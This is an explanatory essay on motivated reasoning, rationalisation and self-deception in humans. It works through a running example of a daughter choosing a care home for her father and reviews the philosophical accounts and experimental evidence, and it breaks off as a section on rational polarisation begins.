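# Motivated reasoning, self-deception and trust in one's own judgement

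## What are motivated reasoning, rationalisation and self-deception?

Motivated reasoning is reasoning shaped by a wish for a particular conclusion. Rationalisation and self-deception are closely related. A person who rationalises finds reasons for a belief or an act after something else has produced it, and a person who deceives herself gains or keeps a belief against strong evidence because she wants it to be true. People have remarked on the tendency for centuries. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025), a review of the research, opens with a passage from 1620 in which Francis Bacon described how the mind, once it has settled on an opinion, makes everything else fit and finds grounds to dismiss counterexamples. Psychologists and economists now study the tendency by experiment. Philosophers and lawyers ask what someone who knows about it should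 make of her own conclusions, and whether she should act on them when other people will bear the consequences.

Suppose a daughter manages her elderly father's money and care because he no longer can, and she will inherit whatever remains when he dies. He now needs to move into a care home, and one of the two within reach costs a third less than the other. She visits both, reads what she can find, talks to the staff, and comes to think the cheaper home would be just as good for him. She is fond of her father and took two days off work for the visits. If someone asked whether the inheritance had anything to do with her view, she would sincerely say no.

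She has a stake in the answer, meaning she stands to gain or lose depending on which conclusion she reaches. Her stake is money, but a stake can also be position, loyalty or self-image. A daughter who had once promised never to put her father "somewhere cheap" would have a stake in the opposite conclusion.

### Three questions in one decision

This daughter's case raises three questions that are easily confused. The first-order question is whether the cheaper home is as good for him, which depends on facts about the home, such as its night staff, its food and whether anyone there will talk to him. The second-order question is whether the reasoning behind her judgement of the homes is reliable, given what she stands to inherit. The question of permission is whether she may move him there on the strength of her own judgement.

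Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. The cheaper home may be excellent even if she chose it out of greed. Her judgement may be sound, but she still might not be entitled to act on it alone, because her brother can't tell from outside whether it is. Or she may have good reason to distrust herself and still have to choose by Friday because nobody else will. Her most likely mistake is to respond to a doubt about her reasoning by visiting the homes again. A second visit is more work on the first-order question, and it won't resolve the doubt if the same wish biases that visit.

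### How a wish gets into the reasoning

The most influential account of motivated reasoning is the psychologist Ziva Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). Kunda defined a motive as any wish or preference about the outcome of a piece of reasoning, and she distinguished two kinds of goal. Someone with an accuracy goal wants the right conclusion, whatever it may be, and uses the beliefs and methods she considers most appropriate. Someone with a directional goal wants a particular conclusion, and uses the beliefs and methods she considers most likely to produce it. Since people with either goal rely on their own judgement of which methods to use, wanting to be right helps only a person who has a better method available and recognises it as better. Kunda allowed that trying harder can make the reasoning worse when the person trusts a faulty method.

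Kunda counts both kinds as motivated reasoning. Hutmacher and colleagues note that most researchers now use the term only for cases where a directional goal is strong and outweighs the wish for accuracy. They also treat the two goals as separate quantities, so a person can have a lot of both, although some researchers see them as opposite ends of one scale. The first view fits the daughter better, because she wants to know which home is good and also wants it to be the cheap one. Kunda interpreted some experiments as showing this kind of mixture, in which the wish to be right made people look harder while the wish for a particular answer biased how they interpreted what they found. On that reading, the two days of visits are evidence that the daughter made an effort, but they are little help in judging whether her interpretation was biased.

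Kunda's central claim is that people cannot believe whatever they like just because they want to. A person who wants to reach a conclusion tries to build a justification for it that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and she draws the conclusion only if she can find enough support. Her wish influences how she searches her memory for supporting facts and rules. If those fall short, she may combine what she knows into a new belief that supports the conclusion.

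The daughter remembers that her father never liked fuss and that a friend's mother was miserable in an expensive place. She infers that he would feel out of place somewhere grand. Both memories are genuine and the inference is plausible. But she doesn't consider that he has always slept badly with traffic outside, and that the cheaper home is on a main road. If the home on the main road had been the more expensive one, she might have thought of the traffic first.

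She may also shift the standard of comparison. Hutmacher and colleagues describe this in political judgement, where people judge a politician they dislike by how politicians ought to behave and one they like by how politicians actually behave. The daughter can judge the cheap home against what care homes are usually like and the expensive one against what a home at that price ought to be like. Or she may vary her effort, skimming a favourable review but going through an unfavourable one line by line, looking for mistakes. Researchers dispute whether motivation mainly changes the kind of thinking people do or the amount of it, though it could well do both.

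The reasoner doesn't feel that she is cheating. Kunda called this an "illusion of objectivity", a phrase she borrowed from the psychologists Pyszczynski and Greenberg. The reasoner does not realise that her goal is biasing her search, or that she has recalled only part of what she knows. Nor does she realise that a different goal would have brought other facts to mind, and that on another day she might have made an honest-looking case for the opposite conclusion. The limit itself contributes to the illusion, because the daughter really did check that her reasons would convince a neutral listener, and they would.

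This limit is more reassuring for some questions than for others. If the cheaper home had lost its licence, she would give it up. Hutmacher and colleagues cite research suggesting that people reach a tipping point when enough evidence piles up against the view they prefer. They also cite an argument that people mostly avoid beliefs that would quickly cause them trouble in everyday life, such as believing they are gifted athletes when any race would show otherwise. But they report that motivated reasoning is most prevalent where the information is ambiguous, and the comparison of two care homes is very ambiguous, because it is easy to make a respectable case for either. Everyday life is also a poor check on her judgement here, because her father is the one who has to live in the home if she is wrong.

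Money is also unlikely to be the daughter's only motive. According to Hutmacher and colleagues, the most obvious triggers of motivated reasoning are goals that involve a person's self-image or identity. They also discuss, but don't settle, a proposal that seemingly unrelated goals trigger it only through self-image. On this view, a coffee drinker who disputes bad news about coffee may be defending the sort of person she is as much as her enjoyment of coffee. The daughter's two motives would fit together, because she could prefer the cheaper home for the money but would need to believe it was just as good to see herself as a good daughter. If she didn't mind being a bad daughter, she could choose the cheaper home without that belief.

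### Rationalisation

In a variant of the case, the daughter signs with the cheaper home on the afternoon she sees the two price lists, and only that evening works out why it was the right choice. This is rationalisation. In *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought*, the philosophers Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016) describe it as a search for justifications by someone who already favours the conclusion. Whatever made her favour it is not good evidence for it, but it biases her search and is left out of her justification. In their example, a newspaper seller gives a woman named Dana a $20 bill in change instead of a $1 bill. She notices at once but walks away with it, thinking that the seller is a fool, that his papers were wet last week, and that everybody keeps wrong change anyway. She would have thought it plainly wrong if she had seen someone else do it.

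Looking for reasons after the fact is often harmless. Schwitzgebel and Ellis point out that readers are right to look for flaws in an ice-cream manufacturers' study of the health benefits of ice cream, because they have good grounds for suspicion. The search goes wrong when a factor with no bearing on the truth influences it. Schwitzgebel and Ellis offer two tests. If the justifications had not been available, would the person have stayed about as confident, either by finding others or by giving up on justifying the belief? And without the preference, would those justifications have seemed good enough? The daughter who signed first would have found another reason if the one about fuss had failed, so she does badly on the first test. She also does badly on the second if she would have thought her reasons weak coming from a cousin who stood to inherit.

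The tests describe symptoms of rationalisation but don't define it, because a determined rationaliser sometimes gives up when she can't find a plausible reason, and sometimes finds a good one. The line between rationalisation and motivated reasoning is not sharp. Roughly, a wish can bias the daughter's thinking while she is still undecided, but she can rationalise only once she has a conclusion or an act to defend.

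In *Rationalization is rational*, the psychologist Fiery Cushman (2020) argues that rationalisation is better than its reputation. A person who rationalises acts first, then invents the beliefs and desires that would have made the act rational, and often adopts them. Cushman argues that this helps people on average, because habit, instinct and social norms produce much of what they do, and these carry useful information that conscious reasoning lacks. For example, an infant who instinctively pulls back from an edge and concludes that heights are dangerous has learned something true, even though that belief was not why she pulled back.

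Suppose the daughter signed because the way the staff at the expensive home spoke to the residents put her off, before she could have said what bothered her. The reasons she makes up that evening may then reflect something real. But if the price list moved her, her reasons about her father's comfort contain no information about his comfort. Cushman's defence works for her only if she was responding to something relevant to her father's comfort, and she is badly placed to know whether she was. Cushman grants that rationalisation fails in particular cases.

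### Self-deception, wishful thinking and lying

In a variation on this case, she has strong evidence that the cheaper home is worse. She has read an inspection report describing falls at night with nobody on duty, and a former neighbour who lives there has told her he wants to leave. She still believes the home is just as good, and when the inspectors' follow-up arrives by email, she finds she has no time to open it. Philosophers disagree about nearly everything in self-deception, but the minimal description in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) fits her: some motive or emotion leads a person to adopt and keep what seems to be a false belief despite the evidence, and she may behave in ways that hint at some awareness of the truth. Two old paradoxes are whether she must at some level know the truth and how anyone could knowingly trick herself.

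The philosopher Alfred Mele gives a set of conditions that are together sufficient for self-deception and don't require a hidden second belief. The person's belief is false, and she holds it because her desires biased how she treated the relevant information. The information she has supports the opposite belief better, and she consciously thinks there is a significant chance that the opposite is true. She also wrongly thinks she reached her belief through proper critical reflection. The condition about evidence most clearly separates self-deception from motivated reasoning in general, which can also occur when the evidence is evenly balanced and can lead to a true belief. Mele's falsity condition is hard to apply in practice, because someone choosing a care home doesn't yet know whether her belief is false. The looser definition, a belief held against strong evidence because one wants it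 to be true, can be applied at the time.

The last condition is needed to meet an objection from the philosopher Richard Holton. If the daughter cheerfully admits that she is leaving the email unopened because she would rather not know, she is wilfully ignorant but not mistaken about herself.

A wishful thinker has less contrary evidence to overcome than a self-deceiver. The daughter has seen only the brochure for the cheaper home, with its garden, and believes it because it would be convenient if it were true. Some philosophers hold that only the self-deceiver intends to deceive herself. Others say that the self-deceiver recognises the evidence against her belief, or at least has more of it, and does more to get around it.

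Under the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a person lies when she makes a statement she believes to be false to another person, intending that person to believe it. The daughter lies if she thinks the cheaper home is worse and tells her brother that it is just as good. If she believes what she tells him, she is not lying, even if she is wrong. If she truthfully tells him that the inspectors came in the spring, hoping he will assume they were satisfied, she misleads him without lying. Nobody can lie to herself in this sense, since the definition requires another person. Schwitzgebel and Ellis also exclude deliberate lies from rationalisation, because the rationaliser has to accept her reasons, at least weakly and for the moment. The brother may therefore satisfy himself that the daughter is sincere and still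 know very little about whether she is right.

### Bias without a motive

In a version of this case with no money at stake, the state pays for either home, the father has nothing to leave, and the daughter does not care which home is chosen. She happens to visit the cheaper one first and forms a good impression. From then on, she checks for things she would expect to find if that impression were correct, such as a clean entrance hall and a friendly receptionist. She finds them and grows more confident.

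Confirmation bias is the unwitting tendency to seek and interpret evidence in ways that favour a belief one already has. In *Confirmation Bias*, Nickerson (1998) distinguishes it from deliberately building a one-sided case, as a barrister does, and stresses that it can be motivated or unmotivated. People slant evidence when they have a belief to protect, but also when they have nothing at stake.

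The unmotivated daughter's error was to think only about what a good home would be like, and not a bad one, which is why she looked at the entrance hall. How strongly an observation supports a belief depends on how probable the observation is if the belief is true, divided by how probable it is if the belief is false. Suppose 90% of good homes have a clean entrance hall, and so do 80% of poor ones. The ratio is about 1.1, so if she started from an even chance that the home was good, the clean hall should raise that to about 53%. If 90% of good homes but only 30% of poor ones have a nurse awake all night, the ratio is 3, and finding the nurse should raise the chance from 50% to 75%.

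The daughter who will inherit and the daughter who will not may look exactly the same from outside. Researchers face the same difficulty because people so often already believe what they want to be true, and much of the argument over the experimental evidence is about how to separate the effects of wanting something to be true from those of already believing it. Removing the daughter's stake would not by itself make her reasoning fair, since her existing beliefs could still bias it.

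### Credence and calibration

Percentages like these express credences. A credence is a degree of belief written as a number from 0 to 1, where 0 means certainty that the claim is false, 1 means certainty that it is true, and 0.5 means that it is equally likely to be either. Credences are useful here because a wish can make someone more confident than the evidence supports, even when the claim is true. If the daughter's evidence supports a credence of 0.55 that the cheaper home is as good and she holds 0.8, she has been unfair to her father even if the home turns out well.

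Calibration is the match between a person's confidence and how often she is right. Suppose the daughter has made 50 judgements, each with a credence of 0.8. If 40 of them were right, she is well calibrated at that level. If only 30 were, she was right 60% of the time, and anyone relying on her should be less confident in such judgements than she is.

Only a set of judgements can be calibrated or uncalibrated, and it matters a great deal which set. The daughter may have an excellent record at work, where she gains nothing by one answer over another, but that record would be little evidence of how reliable her judgements are when she stands to inherit. The second-order question about her is then roughly how many of the judgements people make with 0.8 confidence, and with this much to gain, turn out to be right. She can hardly learn this from her own history, because she chooses a home for her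 father once and never sees how he would have done in the other.

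## How can people deceive themselves?

When one person lies to another, the liar knows the truth and the victim does not. If the daughter lies to her brother about the cheaper home and he believes her, the lie has worked because he can't see what she is doing. To deceive herself in the same way, she has to be both the liar and the victim, which produces two paradoxes.

The static paradox is about her state of mind at one moment. As the deceiver she must believe that the cheaper home is worse, and as the victim she must believe that it is just as good, but it is hard to see how anyone could consciously believe both. The dynamic paradox is about how she comes to deceive herself. To fool herself on purpose she needs a plan, but she shouldn't fall for it, because the plan is her own and she knows it is deceitful.

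The philosopher Mary Haight, quoted in Encyclopedia.com's *Self-Deception*, concluded that self-deception is literally a paradox and therefore never happens. Most philosophers think people plainly do something like it. They disagree about whether to drop the comparison with lying or keep it by dividing the mind into parts.

### Davidson's divided mind

The philosopher Donald Davidson kept both the intention and the contradictory beliefs in his account of self-deception. On his definition, the daughter has evidence that makes her think the cheaper home is probably worse. That thought moves her to do something intended to make herself believe the opposite, even if she only turns away from the evidence. She still has the original thought after she comes to believe the opposite, and Davidson held that self-deception is a philosophical problem because the two states exist together.

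Davidson's answer to the static paradox distinguishes believing a contradiction from believing two claims that contradict each other. Nobody can believe, as a single thought, that the home is as good and also not as good. But a person might believe each half if she never put them together. In his *Paradoxes of Irrationality* (2004), the mind contains semi-independent structures of beliefs, desires and memories, which can keep the two halves apart. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Self-Deception*, he denied that these structures were separate agents, and compared the self-deceiver's mind to a brain after a lobotomy, perhaps a self-inflicted one.

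This fits the unopened email fairly well. The daughter opens dozens of messages a day but doesn't find time for this one. It would be odd for her to avoid the inspectors' follow-up in particular if no part of her believed it contained bad news.

The main objection is that the hidden part of the mind would have to do so much that it would be close to being a second person. In *Self-Deception*, Van Leeuwen (2013) points out that a deceiving subsystem would need the goal of deceiving, a belief in the truth, knowledge of what the main system already knows, and some way of passing information to it. The philosopher Mark Johnston complained that Davidson's view, taken literally, turns the self-deceiver into the victim of something like multiple personality.

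Davidson would reply that he needs only a boundary between attitudes, not a separate agent behind it. This reply works better against the static paradox than against the dynamic one. A boundary can keep two beliefs apart, but an intention to deceive has to work across it, leading her to avoid the threatening email in particular without her noticing the intention's influence. Some psychologists have reported that people can pursue goals flexibly without being aware of them, which would help explain how this is possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes that research as controversial, and some philosophers doubt that it applies to self-deception.

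Some intentionalists (those who think self-deception is intentional) instead separate the deceiver from the victim by time. An official destroys the records of her own wrongdoing and plants false diary entries, expecting to forget that she did so. A year later she reads the diary and believes she is innocent. She never holds both beliefs at once, and her plan works because she no longer remembers it. People could certainly do this, but the daughter isn't waiting to forget anything, since she believes the home is fine while the inspection report is still in her bag.

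### Mele's account without a plan

Alfred Mele dropped the comparison with lying. In *Real Self-Deception*, Mele (1998) argued that deceiving someone can mean just causing them to believe something false, which people often do by accident. He once told his son that the boy's keys were on his desk, because he thought they were. His son then believed something false, although Mele had neither known the truth nor intended to mislead him. If deceiving another person requires neither knowledge nor intention, there is no reason to require them for self-deception.

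Mele's conditions for self-deception do not include an intention to deceive. His original list required, among other things, that the bias cause the belief in the normal way and not by some fluke. To answer critics, he later added conditions about suspicion and misplaced trust in one's own reasoning.

He also thinks that a self-deceiver's own evidence need not favour the opposite belief, because she can gather information so selectively that all of it supports her view. If the daughter had avoided the inspection report as well as the email, she might have had a folder full of good reasons for choosing the cheaper home, and her brother could have read all of it without finding anything wrong.

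Mele describes four ways in which a desire can produce the belief:

- A person may explain away evidence against what she wants. Don, whose paper a journal has rejected, decides that the referees misunderstood a difficult point. When he rereads their comments a few weeks later, he sees that they were right.
- She may count contrary evidence as support. Sid is in love with his classmate Roz, who refuses to date him and reminds him that she has a boyfriend. He concludes that she is playing hard to get.
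- She may keep her attention on the welcome evidence. Ann has evidence that her husband is having an affair, but tells herself it would be a waste of time to think about it, or finds that her mind wanders whenever the subject comes up.
- She may look harder in some places than in others. A historian who hopes that Plato shared her own view finds obscure passages that support it and misses obvious ones that don't.

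Desire can also affect judgement through biases that need no motive. People remember vivid information more easily, so the friendly receptionist stays in the daughter's memory. Because she wants the cheaper home to be good, she starts with the hypothesis that it is, and ordinary confirmation bias can then lead her to look mainly for evidence that supports it.

A self-deceiver can still act deliberately. In another of Mele's examples, a twelve-year-old named Beth has lost her father. Because it comforts her, she deliberately lingers over photographs of the two of them playing and turns her mind away from the times he left her behind to play ball with her brothers. She comes to believe, falsely, that she was the person he loved most, though she never intended to give herself that belief.

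*An Agentive Non-Intentionalist Theory of Self-Deception* (Lynch, 2017) argues that people can deceive themselves through things they do on purpose, without intending to deceive themselves. Lynch draws on a 1992 experiment in which Liberman and Chaiken gave women several reports on a supposed link between caffeine and a breast disease. Coffee drinkers paid as much attention to the threatening reports as to the reassuring one, but they found more flaws in the threatening reports and fewer in the reassuring one than women who drank no coffee. Lynch infers that the coffee drinkers were deliberately looking for flaws but did not intend to deceive themselves. Looking for flaws in a report is not improper. The bias came from not looking as hard for flaws in the reassuring report, which a person can fail to do without intending to or noticing.

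### The costs of being wrong

Mele also draws on the work of the psychologists James Friedrich, Yaacov Trope and Akiva Liberman. People stop testing a hypothesis when they are confident enough, and the confidence they require depends on how bad each possible mistake would be for them. Mele's example is a man accused of treason. His parents would suffer terribly if they wrongly believed him guilty, so they need little evidence to accept that he is innocent. The intelligence agents who work for him would be in danger if they wrongly believed him innocent, so they need a great deal of evidence to accept it, even if they like him and hope he is loyal.

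Suppose the daughter will stop investigating once she is 60% sure that the cheaper home is good, but will accept that it is poor only when she is 95% sure. If she starts from an even chance, she needs evidence that is 1.5 times as probable if the home is good as if it is poor to reach the first threshold, and evidence that is 19 times as probable if it is poor as if it is good to reach the second. Learning that a nurse is awake all night, if that is three times as probable in a good home as in a poor one, is enough to end her search in the home's favour. She would need three independent facts of the same strength against the home, with a combined ratio of 27, before she accepted that it is poor.

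Her credence might be accurate at every step, and 75% could be exactly right after she sees the nurse. Her mistake would be to stop looking once she reaches 75% when she would have kept looking if the evidence had pointed the other way.

Lynch doubts that this model explains much self-deception. An engineer who demands overwhelming evidence before he passes an aeroplane as safe also has unequal thresholds, but he is being cautious rather than deceiving himself. He may not believe that the plane is unsafe, since a person can act on an assumption without believing it. Lynch also objects that believing their son guilty would distress the parents whether or not he was, so their distress wouldn't be a result of being mistaken. And wrongly believing what one wants to believe often does serious harm too. For example, a coffee drinker who wrongly dismisses a health warning may become ill.

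### Selectivity and tension

Intentionalists also raise what José Luis Bermúdez called the selectivity problem, which is that people want many things to be true without deceiving themselves about them. In William Talbott's example, a driver on a steep mountain road hears frightening noises when he presses the brakes. He badly wants the brakes to be in good condition but is unlikely to believe that they are. If desire biases belief automatically, it should do so here. Talbott concludes that people deceive themselves when they intend to, though they are not conscious of the intention.

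Mele can answer that a driver needs a great deal of evidence before he will trust his brakes, because he may die if he is wrong. Bermúdez objected that people with a lowered threshold still don't always deceive themselves. That is true, but intentionalists have the same problem. If Don intended to deceive himself about the rejection but not, a month earlier, about whether his paper was ready to submit, something must explain why he formed the intention only once. Mele points out that whatever explains this might also explain the bias directly, in which case the intention adds nothing to the explanation. Perhaps Don was afraid of submitting a bad paper and had no comparable fear of misjudging the referees.

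Self-deceivers sometimes behave as though they know the truth, which is harder for Mele to explain. Dr Androvna, a cancer specialist in an example from the philosopher Amélie Rorty, believes she does not have cancer, but she draws up a detailed will and writes unusually affectionate letters that read like farewells. Critics such as Robert Audi say she must know the truth at some level. Mele replies that she need only think there is a significant chance she is ill, and a person can think that while believing she is well. A suspicion would also be enough to make the daughter dread the email.

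This reply is convincing for people who hesitate, but less convincing for someone whose actions all fit the belief she denies. Some philosophers say that such a person doesn't hold the welcome belief and merely avows it, or wrongly believes that she believes it. But then it is hard to say who has been deceived. Van Leeuwen describes a businesswoman who takes out a loan because she expects profits that her accounts don't support. She risks money on the belief, so she doesn't merely avow it.

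### Believing what one fears

Some people deceive themselves into believing something they would hate to be true. A jealous husband, for example, becomes convinced on scant evidence that his wife is unfaithful. Philosophers call this "twisted" self-deception. It is awkward for intentionalists, who have to explain why anyone would set out to acquire such a belief, and for Mele, who has to find a motive that leads to it.

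The husband may suspect his wife because he wants to keep her, and suspicion keeps him watchful for rivals. Annette Barnes suggested that such beliefs can reduce anxiety. A person who fears a fire comes to believe that she left the stove on, goes back to check, and feels better. Mele again points to how bad each possible mistake seems to the person. The husband dreads looking like a fool, so wrongly trusting his wife seems worse to him than wrongly suspecting her. Dana Nelkin proposed that self-deception always comes from a desire to hold the belief, which a person can have without wanting the belief to be true. Critics find it strange that someone would want to hold a belief regardless of the facts. Other philosophers give emotion the main role, because fear can make a person discount good news.

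Twisted cases matter for anyone trying to correct their own bias. Suppose the daughter fears being the kind of person who would put her father in a cheap home to protect her inheritance. She may conclude from weak evidence that the cheaper home is terrible, even though she would save money if it were good. Her brother, knowing that she stands to inherit, might take her conclusion as proof that she is being fair. If she then tried to correct for greed by favouring the expensive home even more, she would make the error worse.

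### Deceiving oneself to deceive others

The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers proposed a reason why people can deceive themselves. Liars give themselves away through shifty eyes, sweaty palms and a croaky voice. Someone who believes her own story has nothing to hide, so natural selection may have favoured people who could deceive themselves. In 2011, Trivers and the psychologist William von Hippel argued that self-deception also spares people the mental effort of keeping up a lie and softens retaliation if others find out. People who overrate themselves also show more confidence than they otherwise could, which helps them advance.

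In *Deception and Self-Deception* (2019), the economists Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele tested whether people deceive themselves in order to persuade others, using two experiments with 688 participants in total. Participants first took a demanding cognitive test. The researchers then told half of them that they could earn money by convincing other people, in a short face-to-face meeting, that they had done well. Before the meetings, everyone privately reported how well they thought they had done. Those who expected to have to persuade someone were significantly more overconfident than the rest. To test whether confidence made people more persuasive, the researchers also gave participants imprecise feedback on their results, which raised some people's confidence and lowered others' partly by chance. Those whose confidence rose were more persuasive.

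Because participants were randomly assigned, this is good evidence that the prospect of persuading someone can inflate a person's private opinion of herself. It is much weaker evidence for an evolutionary explanation, since people could learn from experience that confidence is persuasive. The participants were also judging their performance on a test they had taken minutes before, not something they had strong evidence against. Still, the result applies directly to the daughter, who has a brother to convince. Preparing to argue for the cheaper home may make her surer that it is good, and her sincerity may make him surer too.

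Critics of the evolutionary proposal cite data suggesting that people who deceive themselves a lot seem less trustworthy to others. They add that most people are poor at detecting lies, so liars would gain little from hiding their lies better, and that self-deceivers often fool nobody else. Mele noticed a problem with Trivers's version of the proposal, in which the self-deceiver still unconsciously believes the truth. If that belief made her palms sweat, it would give her away just as a lie would. The proposal works better if she doesn't believe the truth at all. Van Leeuwen argues that self-deception is a by-product of how the mind works rather than something natural selection favoured for its own sake.

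### Looking for the hidden belief

Psychologists have tried to show in the laboratory that self-deceivers hold two contradictory beliefs at once. Ruben Gur and Harold Sackheim played people recordings of voices. Some participants said a voice was not their own while their skin responded as it usually does when people recognise themselves. Gur and Sackheim took the skin response as a sign of an unconscious belief that the voice was theirs. Mele objects that the body may react to a familiar sound before the person forms any belief. Another team found similar responses to the voices of acquaintances.

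George Quattrone and Amos Tversky ran the best-known study in 1984. Participants twice held a forearm in cold water for as long as they could bear it. Between trials, the researchers told some of them that greater tolerance was a sign of a healthy heart, and told others that lower tolerance was. Participants tended to shift their times in the direction that suggested a healthy heart. Their times could not affect their hearts, so they were only producing a favourable sign. Most denied having tried to do this, but Quattrone and Tversky concluded that many of them also unconsciously believed that they had.

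Mele accepts that the participants behaved this way but rejects that conclusion. They wanted a healthy heart and believed that a change in their times would indicate one, which is enough to explain the change without a further belief about what they were doing. He compares them to a woman who goes to law school because she wants her parents' love, but who sincerely thinks she just wants to be a lawyer. It makes sense to say that she has no belief, even a hidden one, about her real motive.

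Steven Sloman, Philip Fernbach and York Hagmayer found a related effect in 2010 when people tracked dots after learning that speed was a sign of high or low intelligence. The effect appeared only when feedback on performance was vague. This gives some support to the cold-water result, though it isn't a direct replication, and neither study can show that people held a second belief.

In a 2011 study by Zoë Chance, Michael Norton, Francesca Gino and Dan Ariely, some participants took a test with the answer key printed on the page. They scored higher than people without the key, then wrongly predicted that they would also do better on a second test that had no key. Participants made this mistake even when they were paid for accuracy. The researchers concluded that people had cheated and then credited the score to their own ability. But seeing an answer can also make a question look easier than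 it was, which could inflate a prediction even in someone with no wish to feel clever.

Gino and Ariely helped write a 2012 paper on dishonesty. The journal retracted it in 2021 after other researchers found evidence of fabricated data in one of its experiments. Gino and Ariely have both denied fabricating data. The retraction does not concern the answer-key study, but that study is too uncertain to support much by itself.

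### Could someone ask her?

If Davidson is right, the daughter does believe that the cheaper home is worse. A direct question won't reveal that belief, because she will answer sincerely from a part of her mind that is separated from it. Her brother might learn more by watching what she avoids, or by asking whether she would choose the same home for herself. She could also look for what she avoids, such as an email she keeps putting off.

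Under Mele's original conditions, there may be no such belief to find. She has handled the evidence badly and ended up with a belief that seems to her like any other. His later conditions include a conscious thought that she may well be wrong, so asking "How likely is it that this home is worse?" could get a more useful answer than "Do you think it is worse?" But a person who had gathered her evidence selectively enough might have no suspicion to report.

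Lynch adds that even noticing the bias may not shift the belief. The daughter could admit that she examined the expensive home's faults more closely than the cheaper one's and still think the cheaper one is just as good. She doesn't know what she would have found if she had examined the cheaper home as critically, so she has no particular fact to change her mind. Somebody would have to go back and examine it that way to find one.

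## How good is the evidence that wishes distort reasoning?

Kunda and Mele both assume that wanting a conclusion changes how a person handles the evidence for it. Since the 1970s, psychologists have repeatedly found that people are less critical of evidence they like than of evidence they don't. This fits the assumption, but it would also fit people who had no wishes about the answer and just started with different beliefs.

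### Two classic experiments

In 1979 the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper recruited 24 students who supported capital punishment and 24 who opposed it. Every student read about two studies the researchers had made up, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other finding that it doesn't. The researchers swapped the methods between students so that neither result always came with the better method. The students then rated the quality of each study on a scale from −8 to 8. Supporters gave the study that found deterrence an average of 1.5 and the other −1.6. Opponents gave them −2.1 and −0.3.

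After reading the same mixed evidence, supporters said they had become more supportive and opponents more opposed. This is the experiment's most famous result, but also its shakiest. The students were reporting how far they thought their views had moved, and people may be poor judges of that. Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the experiment and ran three large survey experiments of their own, in which they found no sign that unwelcome evidence pushed people further the other way. Unwelcome evidence may have this effect when it comes with abuse. *The Fairest Test* describes experiments with counterarguments tailored to each participant's beliefs. Mild counterarguments made people less certain, while vitriolic ones made their attitudes more extreme.

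In 1992, Peter Ditto and David Lopez gave participants a more personal reason to care about the result. Participants tested their own saliva with a strip of paper, supposedly to find out whether they had an enzyme deficiency. Ditto and Lopez told some of them that an unchanged strip meant they were healthy, and others that it meant they had the deficiency. The strip never changed colour. Participants who had been told this meant a deficiency waited longer before deciding the test was finished, and more of them repeated it. They also rated the test as less accurate and thought of more things in their recent lives that might have interfered with it.

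In 2019 Ditto and colleagues combined 51 experiments on political bias, with more than 18,000 participants in total. People judged the same kind of information more favourably when it suited their own side. The average correlation was about 0.25, which means the match between the information and a person's politics accounted for roughly 6% of the variation in judgements. *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* (2019), a reply to critics, explains that the analysis included only studies that allowed the strongest inferences about bias, in which both liberals and conservatives judged the material. These results make the pattern hard to doubt, but combining the experiments can't reveal what causes it if most of them have the same weakness.

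### The same pattern without a wish

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that the standard designs often share a weakness. A student who supports capital punishment probably both wants it to deter murder and believes that it does. A study that agrees with her fits both the wish and the belief, and one that disagrees conflicts with both. Researchers can randomly assign which study she reads, but they can't change how well it fits her wish without also changing how well it fits her belief.

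Belief alone could be enough, because people reasonably judge a source partly by whether its reports seem true. Someone who sees a thermometer reading 35°C on a frosty morning can conclude that it is probably broken without wishing for cold weather.

Suppose a study is either sound or worthless. A sound study gives the right answer 90% of the time, while a worthless study's answer is a coin toss. Before seeing the result, a reader thinks the two are equally likely. If the study supports a certain claim, how confident should she then be that it is sound?

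If her credence in the claim is 0.8, a sound study would support it with a probability of 0.74. This is the probability that the claim is true and the study is right (0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72) plus the probability that the claim is false and the study is wrong (0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02). A worthless study would support the claim with a probability of 0.5, so her credence that the study is sound should be 0.74 / (0.74 + 0.5), or about 0.60.

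A reader whose credence in the claim is 0.2 gives a sound study only a 0.26 chance of supporting it, so her credence that the study is sound should be 0.26 / (0.26 + 0.5), or 0.34. Neither reader cares whether the claim is true, and both read the same study and followed the same rule, yet one thinks the study is probably sound and the other thinks it probably worthless.

Both readers should still become more confident in the claim after reading the study. The reader who started at 0.8 should rise to 0.90, and the reader who started at 0.2 to 0.37. If they then read a second study of the same kind that contradicts the claim, both should return exactly to where they began. The reader at 0.8 should then give the study she agrees with a 0.55 chance of being sound, and the other a 0.26 chance. So she rates the two studies much as the students did in 1979, but her view of the claim doesn't become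 more extreme. Different starting beliefs can explain the students' ratings without assuming that wishes distorted them, but this simple version of the explanation can't account for why the students thought their views had hardened.

The same objection applies to the saliva test. Suppose 5% of people have a deficiency and a test for it is right 90% of the time. Among 1,000 people, 45 who have the deficiency and 95 who don't will get a bad result. A person with a bad result has only about a one in three chance of having the deficiency, so it makes sense for her to wonder whether something she ate affected the test and to take it again.

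*The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning in Climate Change Preference Formation* (Druckman and McGrath, 2018) argues that someone who rejects a scientific report on climate change may be protecting a belief, or may want the right answer and distrust scientists. Even someone whose views shift away from a message could be reasoning fairly. If she thinks the speaker knows the subject but has interests opposed to her own, she has grounds for doing the opposite of what he recommends. Druckman and McGrath conclude only that the evidence can't show how common motivated reasoning about the climate is, not that it is rare. Knowing the reason for a rejection matters in practice, because a person who distrusts scientists might listen to a source she finds credible, but a person who is protecting a belief would need some other reason to let go of it.

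Hutmacher and colleagues rightly reply that weighing new evidence against earlier evidence is rational only if the person acquired the earlier evidence rationally. Suppose the daughter liked the cheaper home on her first visit because she wanted to like it. On her second visit she could treat every new fact exactly as a Bayesian would, and an experimenter who saw only that visit would find nothing wrong with her reasoning. She would still end up too favourable, because her wish had already raised the credence she started from.

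### Can it be rational to look harder for flaws?

The philosopher Kevin Dorst accepts that people search harder for flaws in evidence they disagree with. In *Rational Polarization*, he argues that this can be rational even when they know they are doing it and can predict how it will shift their opinions.

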